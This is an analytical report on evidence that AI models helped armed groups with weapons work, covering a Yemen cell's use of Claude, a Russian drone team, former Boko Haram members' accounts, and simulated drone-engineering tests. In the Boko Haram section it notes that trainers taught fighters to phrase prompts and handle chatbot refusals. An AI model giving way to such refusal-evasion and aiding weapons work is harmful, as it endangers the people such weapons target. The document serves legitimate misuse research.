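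Mohammed al-Basha, who runs a risk consultancy in Washington, has linked the Houthis to AI more directly. According to Dnews, he told the Wall Street Journal that they had developed domestic manufacturing with the help of AI for drone and missile software. His statement adds nothing to the attribution if he was relying on Anthropic's report, but separate evidence would strengthen it considerably.

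For the question of expertise, the most important uncertainty is whether foreign advisers were involved. Baraa Shiban of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says in The National's *How Houthis gained enough firepower to be major military force* (2026) that members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards are now working inside the Houthi movement. If some of them ran the cell, Claude was helping a state's engineers, and the case would show much less about what an armed group can do without such help.

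### Is a movement that governs territory a fair test?

The Houthis count as a non-state armed group, but they resemble a state in most of the ways that matter for making weapons. They have factories, ports and land for testing them. *From Cave To Coast* (Al-Emad, 2026) attributes their staying power to a captured state, command of tribal codes and divided opponents. The National (2026) cites a Middle East Institute estimate that they number about 350,000, including conscripts and foreign mercenaries.

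The Houthis are unusual even among large armed groups. Siemon Wezeman of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, says in Business Standard's *Non-state groups get new arms from states* (2026) that few such groups have missiles like theirs, because the missiles have to come from a state. Conflict Armament Research has also found the Houthis experimenting with technology it has not documented in any other armed group, including equipment that may be for torpedoes that can wait for a target, according to The National's *Houthis experiment with 'weapons no other armed group possesses'* (2026).

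If the cell was Houthi, its experience can't show what a handful of people in a rented flat could do with Claude. The Houthis are like Group B in the invented example. A group without rockets would have had nothing to run the code on.

But The National reports that Iran has sent engineers to train Houthi specialists, so the Houthis may also gain less from AI than a group with similar workshops and no sponsor.

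It is unclear why a group with Iranian advisers used Claude. Shiban says the Houthis need expertise from Iran more than anything else. The advisers may have been too few or too busy, or the cell may have wanted to learn to work without them, as Ball's remarks suggest. Claude may also just have been quicker. Each explanation implies a different kind of benefit. A cell that wanted independence might gain political freedom from Iran even if Claude was no better than an Iranian engineer. If Claude was merely convenient, it might have saved the cell a few days' work.

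### The strikes on Riyadh airport

On Saturday 10 October 2026, a month after Anthropic published its report, a missile struck a passenger terminal at Riyadh's main airport, King Khalid International, where an attack two days earlier had killed three people, according to Ynet's *Missile strikes Riyadh airport terminal, leaving multiple people wounded*, which cites the Associated Press. Saturday's strike killed 13 people and wounded more than 300, and another attack the next day killed one more, according to Prothom Alo's *One dead in new attack on Saudi airport*, which includes reporting by Reuters. The Houthis claimed responsibility for Saturday's strike.

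Nobody has established a link between these attacks and Claude. UA.News, relaying the Polish broadcaster RMF24, says so in the story with the misleading headline. But the story also says the missiles' range and accuracy reportedly surprised Saudi Arabia, which readers could easily connect with the guidance software described a few paragraphs earlier.

The available evidence points to explanations other than AI. The National reports that the missile used in Saturday's attack was allegedly a Palestine-2, a variant of an Iranian design. Obaid told the newspaper that the Houthis had exploited a gap between the lower and middle layers of Saudi air defences, and had not made a "technological breakthrough". By his department's count, the Saudis were intercepting 85 to 90 per cent of missiles. The only weapon that Anthropic reports the cell firing was a rocket, in a test that apparently failed. AI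 could still have helped with some part of the attacks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The freelance drone team in Russia

Anthropic's report describes another group outside government that used Claude to develop a weapon. In mid-May 2026, GTG-27005, a small team in Russia, probably of freelancers, began a project to build a swarm of small attack drones. It used Claude Code to write and test software directly in its own files. The drones were meant to coordinate with each other, choose targets, including people, and attack without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards.

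The Yemen cell achieved more than that, since it fired a rocket. But the team's project covered a remarkably wide range of software for so few people. Anthropic found nine accounts linked to the group and says eight were used only for ordinary freelance work. This suggests that the group used one account for the weapons software, though more than one person may have had access to it.

Anthropic judged that the team was not a Russian state entity. Mint's *Anthropic says Iran, Russia used Claude for weapons research* overstates this by reporting that the users were "not linked to the state", because Anthropic also found ties to a regional university with a federal research centre. The team also claimed to have received money from the defence ministry and two other Russian funding bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this.

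The team doesn't fit the definition of an armed group either, because nothing suggests that it used force itself. It was more like a small contractor hoping to supply an army. Its case shows that a few software developers can attempt a large weapons project with a coding agent, but it doesn't show that an armed group can use the result. An armed group might still hire such a team, much as the Islamic State hired software suppliers through a front company.

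Anthropic linked the other four weapons cases, three in China and one in Russia, to state or defence-industry work.

### Did AI get the cell past an expertise barrier?

In GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), Akash Shah argues that AI lowered the expertise the Yemen cell needed. He says armed groups have usually lacked people trained in advanced software engineering, and the cell used Claude to get around that shortage. He calls it the first publicly documented case, at this scale, of a non-state group replacing an engineering team with a commercial coding agent to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles. He also sees the Russian team as a sign of a wider pattern, because two groups in different conflicts had independently turned to the same kind of tool.

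In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly told readers to "expect more of this" because AI spreads expertise and capability to more people.

Shah is right that the shortage is real, but he makes the cell sound more successful than the evidence supports. It tried to improve its weapons, but nobody has shown that it succeeded. The only weapon it is reported to have fired was a rocket, which apparently failed, so there is no evidence that Claude improved any ballistic missile's precision or range. The wider pattern Shah describes also rests on two cases that one company found among its own users, and one of those groups claimed to have state funding.

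Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, replied that using a mobile phone to guide a drone or rocket was a project for second-year undergraduates. University rocket clubs in several countries already run their control systems on tiny, cheap computers, and anyone can find open-source code and practise with realistic space games. He concluded that "you don't need AI to do this stuff".

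Robinson's point is a serious objection to any claim that Claude gave the cell an ability it could not otherwise have had. If students can make a small rocket's control system work, a movement with factories and foreign advisers should eventually be able to do the same. But he does not show that the cell would have done it as quickly or with as few people without Claude. Students can openly ask teachers, clubmates and online forums for help. A weapons engineer who asks strangers risks exposure, so a model that answers in private might replace some of that support. A rocket that flies well in a student competition is also far from a reliable weapon.

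The two sides disagree mainly about how the cell would have done without AI. Shah assumes that it would have stalled without software engineers, while Robinson assumes that competent people could have learned what they needed from public sources. Press paraphrases have sometimes treated the question as settled. The Times of Israel, in *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used its AI Claude chatbot*, wrote that the software "would have otherwise required a team of engineers". Anthropic's phrase, "in place of human software engineers", describes how the cell used Claude, but does not establish how many engineers it would have needed or whether it could have found them.

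Anthropic's statement that the actors already knew their hardware fits neither view perfectly. People who understand rockets are not necessarily good programmers, so the cell could have had plenty of rocket engineers but too few software engineers. Shah would then be right about the shortage of software engineers, but the cell would have overcome it only because it had other experts. Adam Baron of the New America think tank told the Associated Press that the Houthis had an "incredible — and deepening — amount of institutional tech savvy", and he counted their use of Claude as part of it. If he is right that the cell was Houthi, it looks more like a skilled organisation that added a useful tool than a group of beginners whom AI had turned into engineers.

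The public resources Robinson relies on have existed for years, while coding agents have improved quickly. Gulf News' *Yemen weapons cell used Claude to develop missile software* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic's simulated weapons tests show the same trend. So AI may have given the cell little advantage over a group of good students, but more than it would have a year earlier.

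Claude probably saved the cell a substantial amount of programming work. It's much less clear whether it reduced the number of failed tests, since Anthropic knows of only one test. A record of how many engineers the cell had before it used Claude, and how long its earlier projects took, would be far better evidence than a longer list of the tasks it gave the model. Probably only the people who worked on the rocket, or their employers, have that information.

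## What do former Boko Haram members say AI did for their weapons work?

The best public evidence on Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, comes from people who were in the camps. Nobody has matched their accounts to records of conversations with an AI model. Anthropic had such records for the Yemen cell but couldn't see its workshop.

Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published this evidence in July 2026 in a report, *God has helped us, and so will AI*. Her interviewees came from both of the movement's rival factions, JAS and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's global network. They said the factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

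### The interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She spoke to each person about twice on average, which gave her a chance to recheck anything that did not fit. ADF, a magazine on African security, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were good witnesses to how the factions used AI because ordinary fighters generally had no access to it, but they can't show how much difference it made to the rest of the force.

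Press reports give different dates for the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* says the last ones were in mid-2025. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. The earliest dates probably come from confusing when the interviews took place with the period they covered. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which carries news agency AFP's interview with Juelich, says the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that only one man could speak about 2025.

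The study covers the chatbots of two or three years ago. The former members say the chatbots answered their questions and people did everything else. They don't report using several copies of a coding agent to write and check software, as the Yemen cell did. A group with the same organisation would get much better technical help from today's models, if it could get past today's safeguards.

### What the fighters asked for

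Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports that a former ISWAP commander listed three main uses of AI: learning about guns and bombs, improving surveillance, and turning ideas for attacks into workable plans. Only the first is strictly weapons work, though requests for tactical advice sometimes led to changes in equipment.

Former members said they used AI to identify captured military hardware and learn how to operate it. In one story retold in NDTV's *God Helped Us, So Will AI*, commanders asked the group's AI specialist how to use some newly acquired firearms, and he told them to "just ask Grok". This hardly counts as adaptation, because the group doesn't change the weapon. The group may gain a type of weapon it has never used, but the manufacturer has already done the engineering. A manual or a former soldier, if the group had one, could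 have given the same help.

AI's help with troubleshooting is more relevant to the shortage of engineers. *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), an Al Jazeera investigation reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them and went back to the chatbot each time they had a problem. A former commander told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

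It is hard to assess how often AI gave good answers, because nobody kept a count and a bomb-maker who died following a bad answer could not be interviewed. The people Juelich met were therefore more likely to be those whom the advice had helped, or at least not harmed.

The best-described modification was to motorcycles. ISWAP had long used them in assaults, and Nigerian forces began digging trenches around their bases to stop them. After a failed attack, fighters asked a chatbot how to jump the trenches. Legit.ng's *Boko Haram Fighters Reportedly Uses AI Tools for Attacks and Other Operations*, which draws on The New York Times, reports that mechanics then altered the motorcycles and riders practised the jump. A former member said they could jump the trenches by the next attack.

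This was plainly adaptation, and people did all the physical work. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The chatbot didn't spare the group trial and error. Without it, more riders might have died, or the commanders might have given up on the idea before anyone died.

The work on drones is harder to classify. Former members told Juelich that AI had played an important role in learning to arm commercial drones. She uses this as her example of how small gains can add up to a new capability, as they had for the Islamic State.

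But the Islamic State had armed its drones by 2017, before any of these chatbots existed, and its operatives visited ISWAP's camps, so they may have been another source of the same knowledge. If they could have taught ISWAP everything it needed to know about drones, the chatbots saved time but were not necessary to build the weapon.

The most serious claims are about explosives. Juelich told Al Jazeera that about ten of the 27 had talked about using AI for work with explosives, according to Dnews' *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»*, a Greek account of the investigation. A former JAS commander said the group's bombs became more powerful after it took a chatbot's advice. Others said AI had helped them design bombs that put fewer of their own side at risk.

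Former ISWAP members also said they consulted AI about recovering explosives from unexploded munitions. The group had good reason to want advice, because fighters had earlier argued about how to deal with an unexploded bomb, which went off while they were handling it and reportedly killed 40 people.

Most of this refined what the factions already did. eNCA reports that chatbots also introduced new types of explosive device, which is the strongest hint of novelty. That is still a modest step for an organisation with experienced bomb-makers, and nothing in the accounts suggests that AI enabled people who had no bombs to make them. No one measured the explosions either, and a more powerful one could have come from better materials, a more practised bomb-maker or better advice.

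Juelich worried less about the information itself, much of which had been in manuals and online for years, than about how the chatbots tailored it to the user's problem. She compared this to having a technical expert on call around the clock. AI might offer more than a manual because users can ask it about failures the manual's writer did not foresee. But a chatbot has to rely on the user's description, and a beginner may leave out an important detail that an experienced colleague in the room might notice.

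The factions also used AI to review failed attacks. Fighters described their tactics to a chatbot, sometimes uploaded footage, and asked what had gone wrong. One former ISWAP fighter said the group had sent 200 men on an operation and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. These reviews concern tactics more than weapons. Reviewing missions was also not new to the wider movement, since the Islamic State's drone operators had done it with paper forms. Losing 60 men would also have given commanders a strong reason to try something else even without a chatbot.

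None of these uses involved building a weapon from scratch. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich writes that its use of AI "remains conventional". Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, says in the Modern Ghana article that the interviews support his own research, which found AI less likely to bring new weapons than to improve what groups could already do. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant".

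### The AI units

Both factions set up specialist units to query the chatbots, turn the output into advice for commanders, and teach some commanders to use AI themselves. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the units had between five and 20 people. One former JAS commander described a unit of 23 that worked in a solar-powered room.

Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the AI tools. They passed their questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a chatbot and sent back the answer. Small Wars Journal says that, to keep oversight, leaders gave access only to trusted and trained people.

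Engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers worked in these units. This is one of the study's most useful findings about expertise, because it means that the factions gave the chatbot to people who already knew about weapons rather than to novices. Such people can ask precise questions, recognise bad answers and turn good ones into instructions that fighters can follow. AI may have let each specialist solve more problems, or problems outside their own field, but the factions still wanted specialists.

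The arrangement also made the skill less dependent on any one person. HSToday points to the people, devices, payments and access rules that the factions had built around AI. If a trained user died or defected, the unit still had the accounts and laptops and could train a replacement. That might reduce the kind of loss the Islamic State suffered in Mosul, though it would not replace a dead bomb-maker's manual skill.

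But a single air strike on the central unit's solar-powered room could have killed several specialists and destroyed their equipment. The factions also relied on Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria to help run their accounts and paid subscriptions, so arresting a few people abroad could have cut them off from some of the chatbots.

Passing questions up and answers down must also have made faults harder to diagnose. A fighter with a faulty weapon would have had to describe the fault to someone who described it to someone else, and diagnosis often depends on small details. Bomb-makers with their own laptops avoided this problem.

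### Why the chatbots came with teachers

Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State introduced ISWAP to AI in about 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. Former members described repeated training sessions in the camps between 2023 and 2025, including one for 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Only one interviewee could speak about 2025, so the evidence for that year's sessions must be thin.

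One former commander called the trainers "the white guys", by which Premium Times says he meant operatives from Libya, France and Arab countries with lighter skin than his. The trainers demonstrated the chatbots on a projector, supplied laptops and set up accounts. They also taught their students how to phrase questions and deal with refusals, and some kept helping afterwards. JAS received its training through different jihadist contacts.

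Safeguards are part of the reason the factions needed a course. Hundreds of millions of people have learned to use chatbots without one, but ordinary users seldom ask for things that a chatbot will refuse. The factions also needed equipment, a means of payment and some protection from surveillance, all of which are hard to get in the region. And someone had to persuade the leaders that the tools were worth the effort.

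ISWAP still relied on outside advisers, who now taught it to use AI as well. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading through the same networks that armed groups have long used to share weapons and drone skills.

Using chatbots is probably much easier to teach than weapon design. Iran's courses for Hamas took months and produced people who could design particular kinds of weapon. ISWAP's trainers could show a roomful of commanders how to ask chatbots about almost any subject, then help them remotely. If the chatbots' answers were good enough, a sponsor could spread technical help more widely with far fewer instructors. The study argues that the Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it runs them as one network. This is reasonable, but Juelich interviewed only former members of the two Nigerian factions.

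The foreign trainers make the effect of AI harder to isolate, because ISWAP got the trainers, new laptops and chatbots from the same source at about the same time. Trainers who knew about weapons may have taught some of what the former members now credit to AI.

### How reliable are the accounts?

Premium Times reviewed the 93-page study and found that many of its central claims could not be independently verified, which Juelich acknowledges. The study contains no chat logs, forensic evidence or company records that link Boko Haram to the chatbots. The interviewees had all left the movement and were recalling events from up to three years earlier. Some may have wanted to impress a foreign researcher, and others to play down their part in the violence.

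The interviewees' enthusiasm is another reason for caution. "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on," one former ISWAP commander said. Other interviewees said that chatbots sometimes refused their requests, so his claim can be true only if the group eventually got past every refusal. The answers may also have been wrong. People who believe that a chatbot knows everything are likely to credit it for successes and blame failures on themselves or bad luck.

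Juelich does not claim to have measured how much AI improved the factions' capabilities, or that it enabled attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. ASIS International goes further, saying the findings indicate uplift and quoting a passage from the study about coordinated drone attacks "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". That passage compares several improvements together with one improvement by itself, not a group that has AI with one that doesn't, so it is not a claim that AI made new attacks possible. The accompanying example, about recruits with aviation knowledge and airport security, also reads more like a general illustration than an account of something Boko Haram did.

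There are still good reasons to take the interviews seriously. ISWAP and JAS are rivals and got their training from different people, yet former members of both described specialist units that served their commanders. They would have had little reason to agree on a false story, although some may have talked to each other after leaving. Some of the details are also unflattering, such as the deaths of eighteen fighters who were learning to jump a trench. Someone boasting about his group's mastery of AI would be unlikely to include that.

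Juelich has also studied the movement for almost a decade. *Antonia Juelich*, a Belfer Center profile from her time as a fellow at Harvard, describes earlier research that drew on extensive fieldwork in Nigeria. That experience should help her find informed people, win their trust and notice when a story doesn't fit, but it is less useful for judging whether a chatbot's advice about a weapon was any good.

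Juelich's findings conflict with what outside observers believed. In June 2025, GNET described African terrorist groups' use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication", and cited a report that ISWAP was using it to edit videos and written messages. The former members say the AI units already existed by then. But outsiders had mostly studied what the groups left online, and a bomb-maker's questions to a chatbot leave no public trace, so their assessment is weak evidence against her findings.

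Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that such interviews are imperfect alone but could become very valuable in combination with other intelligence. Chatbot companies might be able to find accounts that fit the former members' descriptions. The logs would record what the factions asked and what answers they received, but not whether the answers worked. The two factions' agreement is weak evidence that they did, since rivals can easily both overestimate a new tool.

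## How well do AI models do weapons engineering in tests?

Neither Anthropic's records of the Yemen cell nor the interviews with former Boko Haram members show how good the AI's technical help was. In a test, researchers can run a model's code and see whether it works. The most relevant results are in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). For that paper, the company's Frontier Red Team, which measures what AI models can do in risky fields, had five models write flight software for a simulated small drone.

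Four of the models were Anthropic's own: Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The other was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and run it without the developer's oversight.

### Writing software for a simulated drone

The team set three tasks: steering the drone into a chosen vehicle, dropping a payload on a target, and flying a route while satellite navigation was unreliable. For each task, a model received a written brief, a workspace and a fixed number of simulated flights, usually twelve. After each flight, it received the kind of data an engineer would collect from a real test, such as the result, the flight path and sensor recordings. It then revised its software and flew again. The models had no human help or internet access.

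Conditions changed from flight to flight, so a model could not succeed by memorising one scenario. Every model faced the same random variations, which makes the comparison fairer. The vehicle test had nine settings, which differed in how the vehicle moved, how visible it was and what surrounded it. Each model had five trials of twelve launches in each setting, for a total of 540 launches per model.

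The table gives the percentage of launches that hit the vehicle and, for the payload test, the percentage of flights in which the typical drop landed within five metres of the target.

| Test and setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: parked and highly visible | 80 | 70 | 53 | 15 | 5 |
| Vehicle: moving at road speed | 47 | 20 | 17 | 1.6 | 0 |
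| Vehicle: all nine settings | 20 | 13 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Payload: stationary target | Nearly all | 92 | Nearly all | 83 | 92 |
| Payload: moving target | 76 | 77 | 69 | 53 | Under half |
| Payload: weaving target in gusty wind | 28 | 4 | 7 | Almost none | Almost none |

Success rates fell quickly as the vehicle test got harder. When the vehicle's colour stood out less, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8 per cent of launches. No model could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys.

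The combined figures for all nine settings depend heavily on which settings Anthropic chose. The easiest one accounts for nearly half of Opus 5's hits and almost all of Kimi K3's, so a test with more easy settings would have raised every model's score. The combined figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a drone would hit its target in a real war.

In the navigation test, every model except Sonnet 5 could fly the route when the satellite signal was good, typically stopping within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 got within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 typically ended up more than 100 metres away. All five models did poorly when the signal was subtly false, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

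Kimi K3's results were very uneven. It came fairly close to Anthropic's best models at dropping payloads on stationary and moving targets, but was far behind at hitting vehicles and coping with a bad satellite signal. A group that had access only to this model would have had competent help with some parts of the software and very little with others. Anthropic warns that the gap between open-weight models and its own "should not be mistaken for safety", because it expects the gap to close.

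Opus 5 beat both Mythos models on most of these tasks, although Mythos belongs to Anthropic's most capable line. The absence of Fable and Mythos from the weapons cases in Anthropic's misuse report is therefore less reassuring. Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance, because each setting of the vehicle test had only five trials, and the twelve launches in a trial were not independent, since each version of the software was built on the previous one. A rerun could easily shrink or reverse the gap between Mythos Preview (70 per cent) and Mythos 5 (53 per cent), but almost certainly not the gap between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

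### Are the scores a floor?

Anthropic argues that readers should treat the results as "a floor rather than a ceiling". The models worked without web search, finished software to build on or a person to study the flight data with them, but a determined user could have all three. The company also thinks a human partner could correct many of the mistakes that held back the weaker models.

The scoring of the vehicle test supports this argument because it counts every launch, including early experiments with unfinished software. A model that missed six times and then hit six times in a row would score 50 per cent, even though the final version of its software had not missed.

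Twelve days after publishing the tests, Anthropic released a successor, Opus 5.5, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as "a major step up from Opus 5". Nobody has published its scores on these tasks, but it is unlikely to do worse.

But the simulation left out much of what makes the work difficult. Its camera images were far simpler than real ones, so the software had less visual clutter to handle, although Anthropic notes that simple graphics also make it easier to hide a vehicle. The models knew roughly how the vehicle would move and how fast. They could also crash without having to repair or replace a drone, as a real workshop would.

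The most important omission is broken hardware. The simulated flights included wind and sensor noise, but Anthropic does not list loose connections or badly assembled parts among the conditions it varied. When a flight failed, the model could look for the fault in its own code. The tests hardly cover the troubleshooting an engineer does in a workshop, which starts with finding out whether the fault is in the code, the electronics or the frame.

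A model that can write working flight software alone can probably write better software with a competent partner. Its test results alone are therefore a reasonable minimum for the software they could produce together, but not for the weapon, because a group without suitable hardware might still achieve nothing.

Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking that simulated results matter anyway. First, it says its investigators have already found real actors using models successfully for this kind of work, though the only known result from the Yemen cell is a rocket test that apparently failed. The second and better reason is that stronger models pass tests that weaker ones fail, so further progress should lead to real improvements. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much a higher simulator score improves a real weapon. A ten-point gain might mean a much better drone, or one that still fails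 but for a different reason.

### From the simulator to real hardware

Another project checked simulated results against a real drone. In *project pilot*, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in practical settings, on a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The task was to find a particular person in an office and follow them, which both rescuers and spies might want a drone to do. Andon Labs divided the task into five subtasks and simulated each one. Its staff worked with coding agents to write a baseline solution for each subtask, then showed that the solutions worked together on a real drone.

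Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, beat the baseline on four of the five subtasks in at least one of its ten simulated runs. It was weakest at building a map of the office from video, where it reached only about 47 per cent of the baseline. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the baseline software did but could not get from room to room. Errors in the map spread to the steps that relied on it, and the drone flew into a wall where the software had placed a doorway.

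Fable 5's best subtask scores average almost 90 per cent when each is capped at 100 per cent, yet it failed the whole task. We would expect this from the worked example of Groups A and B. It also means progress on the whole task can look sudden. Anthropic expects the whole task to come within reach once a model can build the map.

The result gives some support to simulated testing, since the subtask that went badly in simulation also ruined the real flight. But the test covered only one task in one office, with a slow-flying drone. The project also found that models' average results trailed their best ones by about six months. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three subtasks. An armed group would care about the average, because it cannot choose its best run after firing the weapon.

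Models are also getting better at designing hardware. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware* identifies them as a speakerphone, a voice assistant and a portable virtual pet. The model turned a short instruction into circuits, a printable case, software and a parts list for each device. Fable 5.2 scored 69 per cent on a test of circuit-board layout, up from 25 per cent for Fable 5.

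Earlier models had often produced circuit boards that were 95 per cent complete but useless. The new boards worked without corrections to their circuits, but specialists at Diode Computers, an American circuit-board company, assembled them. Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) adds that the model had no connection to test instruments or manufacturing machines, so engineers also did the physical testing. The model did much of the design work that would once have required an electronics engineer, but people still needed a well-equipped workshop to build and test the boards.

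Finding faults in a physical device may be harder for AI than designing one. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) studied undergraduates who used public chatbots to repair faulty circuits in an exam. The chatbots had extensive knowledge of electronics and made sensible suggestions, but they reasoned poorly from pictures of the circuit and sounded overconfident. Some students lacked the basic knowledge to notice when the advice was wrong. A related paper, *WIP* (2026), found that the user had to keep correcting the model's errors about the physical circuit.

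### What happens when people use the AI

None of these tests measures uplift, or how much a model helps the people using it, and Anthropic acknowledges this about its drone tests. They show only what a model can do alone. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that the results largely point towards AI giving groups with few resources expertise they did not have. That may be true, but showing it would require tests with users.

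A capable AI tool can slow skilled people down instead of helping them, as an early trial with software developers showed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without access to AI. As *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) summarises the result, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks and took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the 19 per cent figure is now mainly of historical interest.

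A newer study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), found something similar among four engineers who program industrial robots at a German company. Each had at least seven years' experience. On two days, eight weeks apart, they did six kinds of realistic task, half with a coding agent and half without. For each kind of task, engineers who used the agent on one day worked without it on the other. One engineer missed the second day.

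The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, compared with 14 of 21 without it. Their team leader also rated the robots' behaviour as worse, on average, when the engineers had used the agent, though he knew when they had used it. The only clear exception was a task that required a lot of repetitive code.

The debugging results are the most relevant to armed groups. The team leader had planted six logical errors in each program. Over the two days, engineers using the agent left 13 of 18 errors uncorrected, while those working without it left 5 of 24. The sample is very small, but the results don't support the idea that an AI agent automatically makes troubleshooting easier.

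Fares and Herbold had earlier shown that a language model could perform key steps of some of these tasks, but the agent did worst on the tasks closest to that research. The engineers asked it to make every change, even adding a comma. In long conversations, it moved away from nearly correct solutions. It could read the code but could not see the simulated robot move, which is how the engineers normally check their work. The engineer who used AI most often did best with the agent, while the one with the most robotics experience finished only one task with it.

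The engineers used an open-weight model on the company's own server because customers' data had to stay in the building. An armed group that wanted to hide its work from AI companies might make a similar choice. But the model was much weaker than the best now available, and Fares and Herbold stress that their study is too small to generalise from. Their review of other research cites evidence that newer coding tools bring larger gains on individual tasks, though the gains are smaller on complex ones.

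By contrast, the team with AI did better in Anthropic's trial with a robot dog. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Both teams had to get the robot to fetch a beach ball, first with its ordinary controller and then with their own software. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet. *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed with their own software, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team 361.

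Claude helped most with integration, in this case connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some wrong information it found online, gave up on the easiest method and succeeded only after the organisers offered a hint. This counts as uplift because Claude's advantage was over web search.

The team without Claude was faster at a couple of subtasks, and members of both teams guessed that it understood the software library better by the end. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code and spent some of its time on distractions. All eight participants used Claude every day at work, so the trial partly measured how badly people cope when they lose a familiar tool. Anthropic assigned participants at random, but with only two teams, one unusually good or bad member could account for much of the difference.

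The follow-up by Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), also called *Project Fetch*, removed the teams. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, gave Claude Opus 4.7 its instructions and approved its commands. The model did the same work in less than ten minutes, but it could not control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that did bring it back.

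The German engineers were experts who rarely needed help with their usual tasks, and most had little experience with AI. Anthropic's researchers knew AI very well but had no experience with the robot, and they had a stronger model. AI plausibly helps most when people lack a particular skill but know how to ask for it. Weapons technicians who are poor programmers might fit that description. But the studies' results could also differ because of the quality of the models, and the two studies can't separate these explanations.

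Companies' own accounts tend to be more favourable. *SemaPLC* (2026), a paper on programming the small computers that control factory machines, cites internal project reports that coding agents reduced development time by an average of 45 per cent. A typical project had previously taken about one person-month. The paper does not describe a comparison group, so the projects may have been easier or the teams better than before.

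### The missing experiment

No published trial has compared enough engineering teams with and without AI on harmless hardware projects to show how much expertise AI replaces. Researchers could run such a trial by asking teams to, for example, repair a faulty greenhouse controller or make a warehouse cart follow a route. They would record how long each team took, how many tests failed, how often the team needed an outside expert, and whether the finished device still worked a week later.

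To measure expertise directly, tests should also vary the number of engineers. If teams of two engineers with AI did as well as teams of five without it, the AI would have replaced three engineers for that kind of project. Taking the AI away halfway through would show whether a team could maintain what it had built, as an armed group would have to if it lost its AI accounts.

Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many people. If 30 per cent of teams finished without AI and 60 per cent finished with it (both figures are invented), researchers would need about 42 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With four people in a team, that comes to 336 people, compared with eight in Anthropic's trial. Varying the number of engineers would require more people.

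*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work instead of pursuing statistical power. Close observation has produced some of the most useful findings so far, including that the engineers asked an agent to add commas. But a planner who wants to know whether a group needs two engineers or five can't get a good estimate from a handful of teams.

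It would also be hard to keep AI away from the comparison teams. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use chatbots after hours. It also warns that results may depend heavily on how well researchers reward success. Paid volunteers might give up on a difficult fault that a committed member of an armed group would work on for weeks.

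*WIP* describes plans for a smaller, controlled study that may come first, in which students repair circuits with planted faults while researchers measure how long the repairs take and how well the circuits work afterwards. If some students had to work without AI, the study would directly measure how much AI helps with troubleshooting, although students repairing a single circuit are very different from a workshop trying to make a whole system work.

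## What still limits a group that has AI help?

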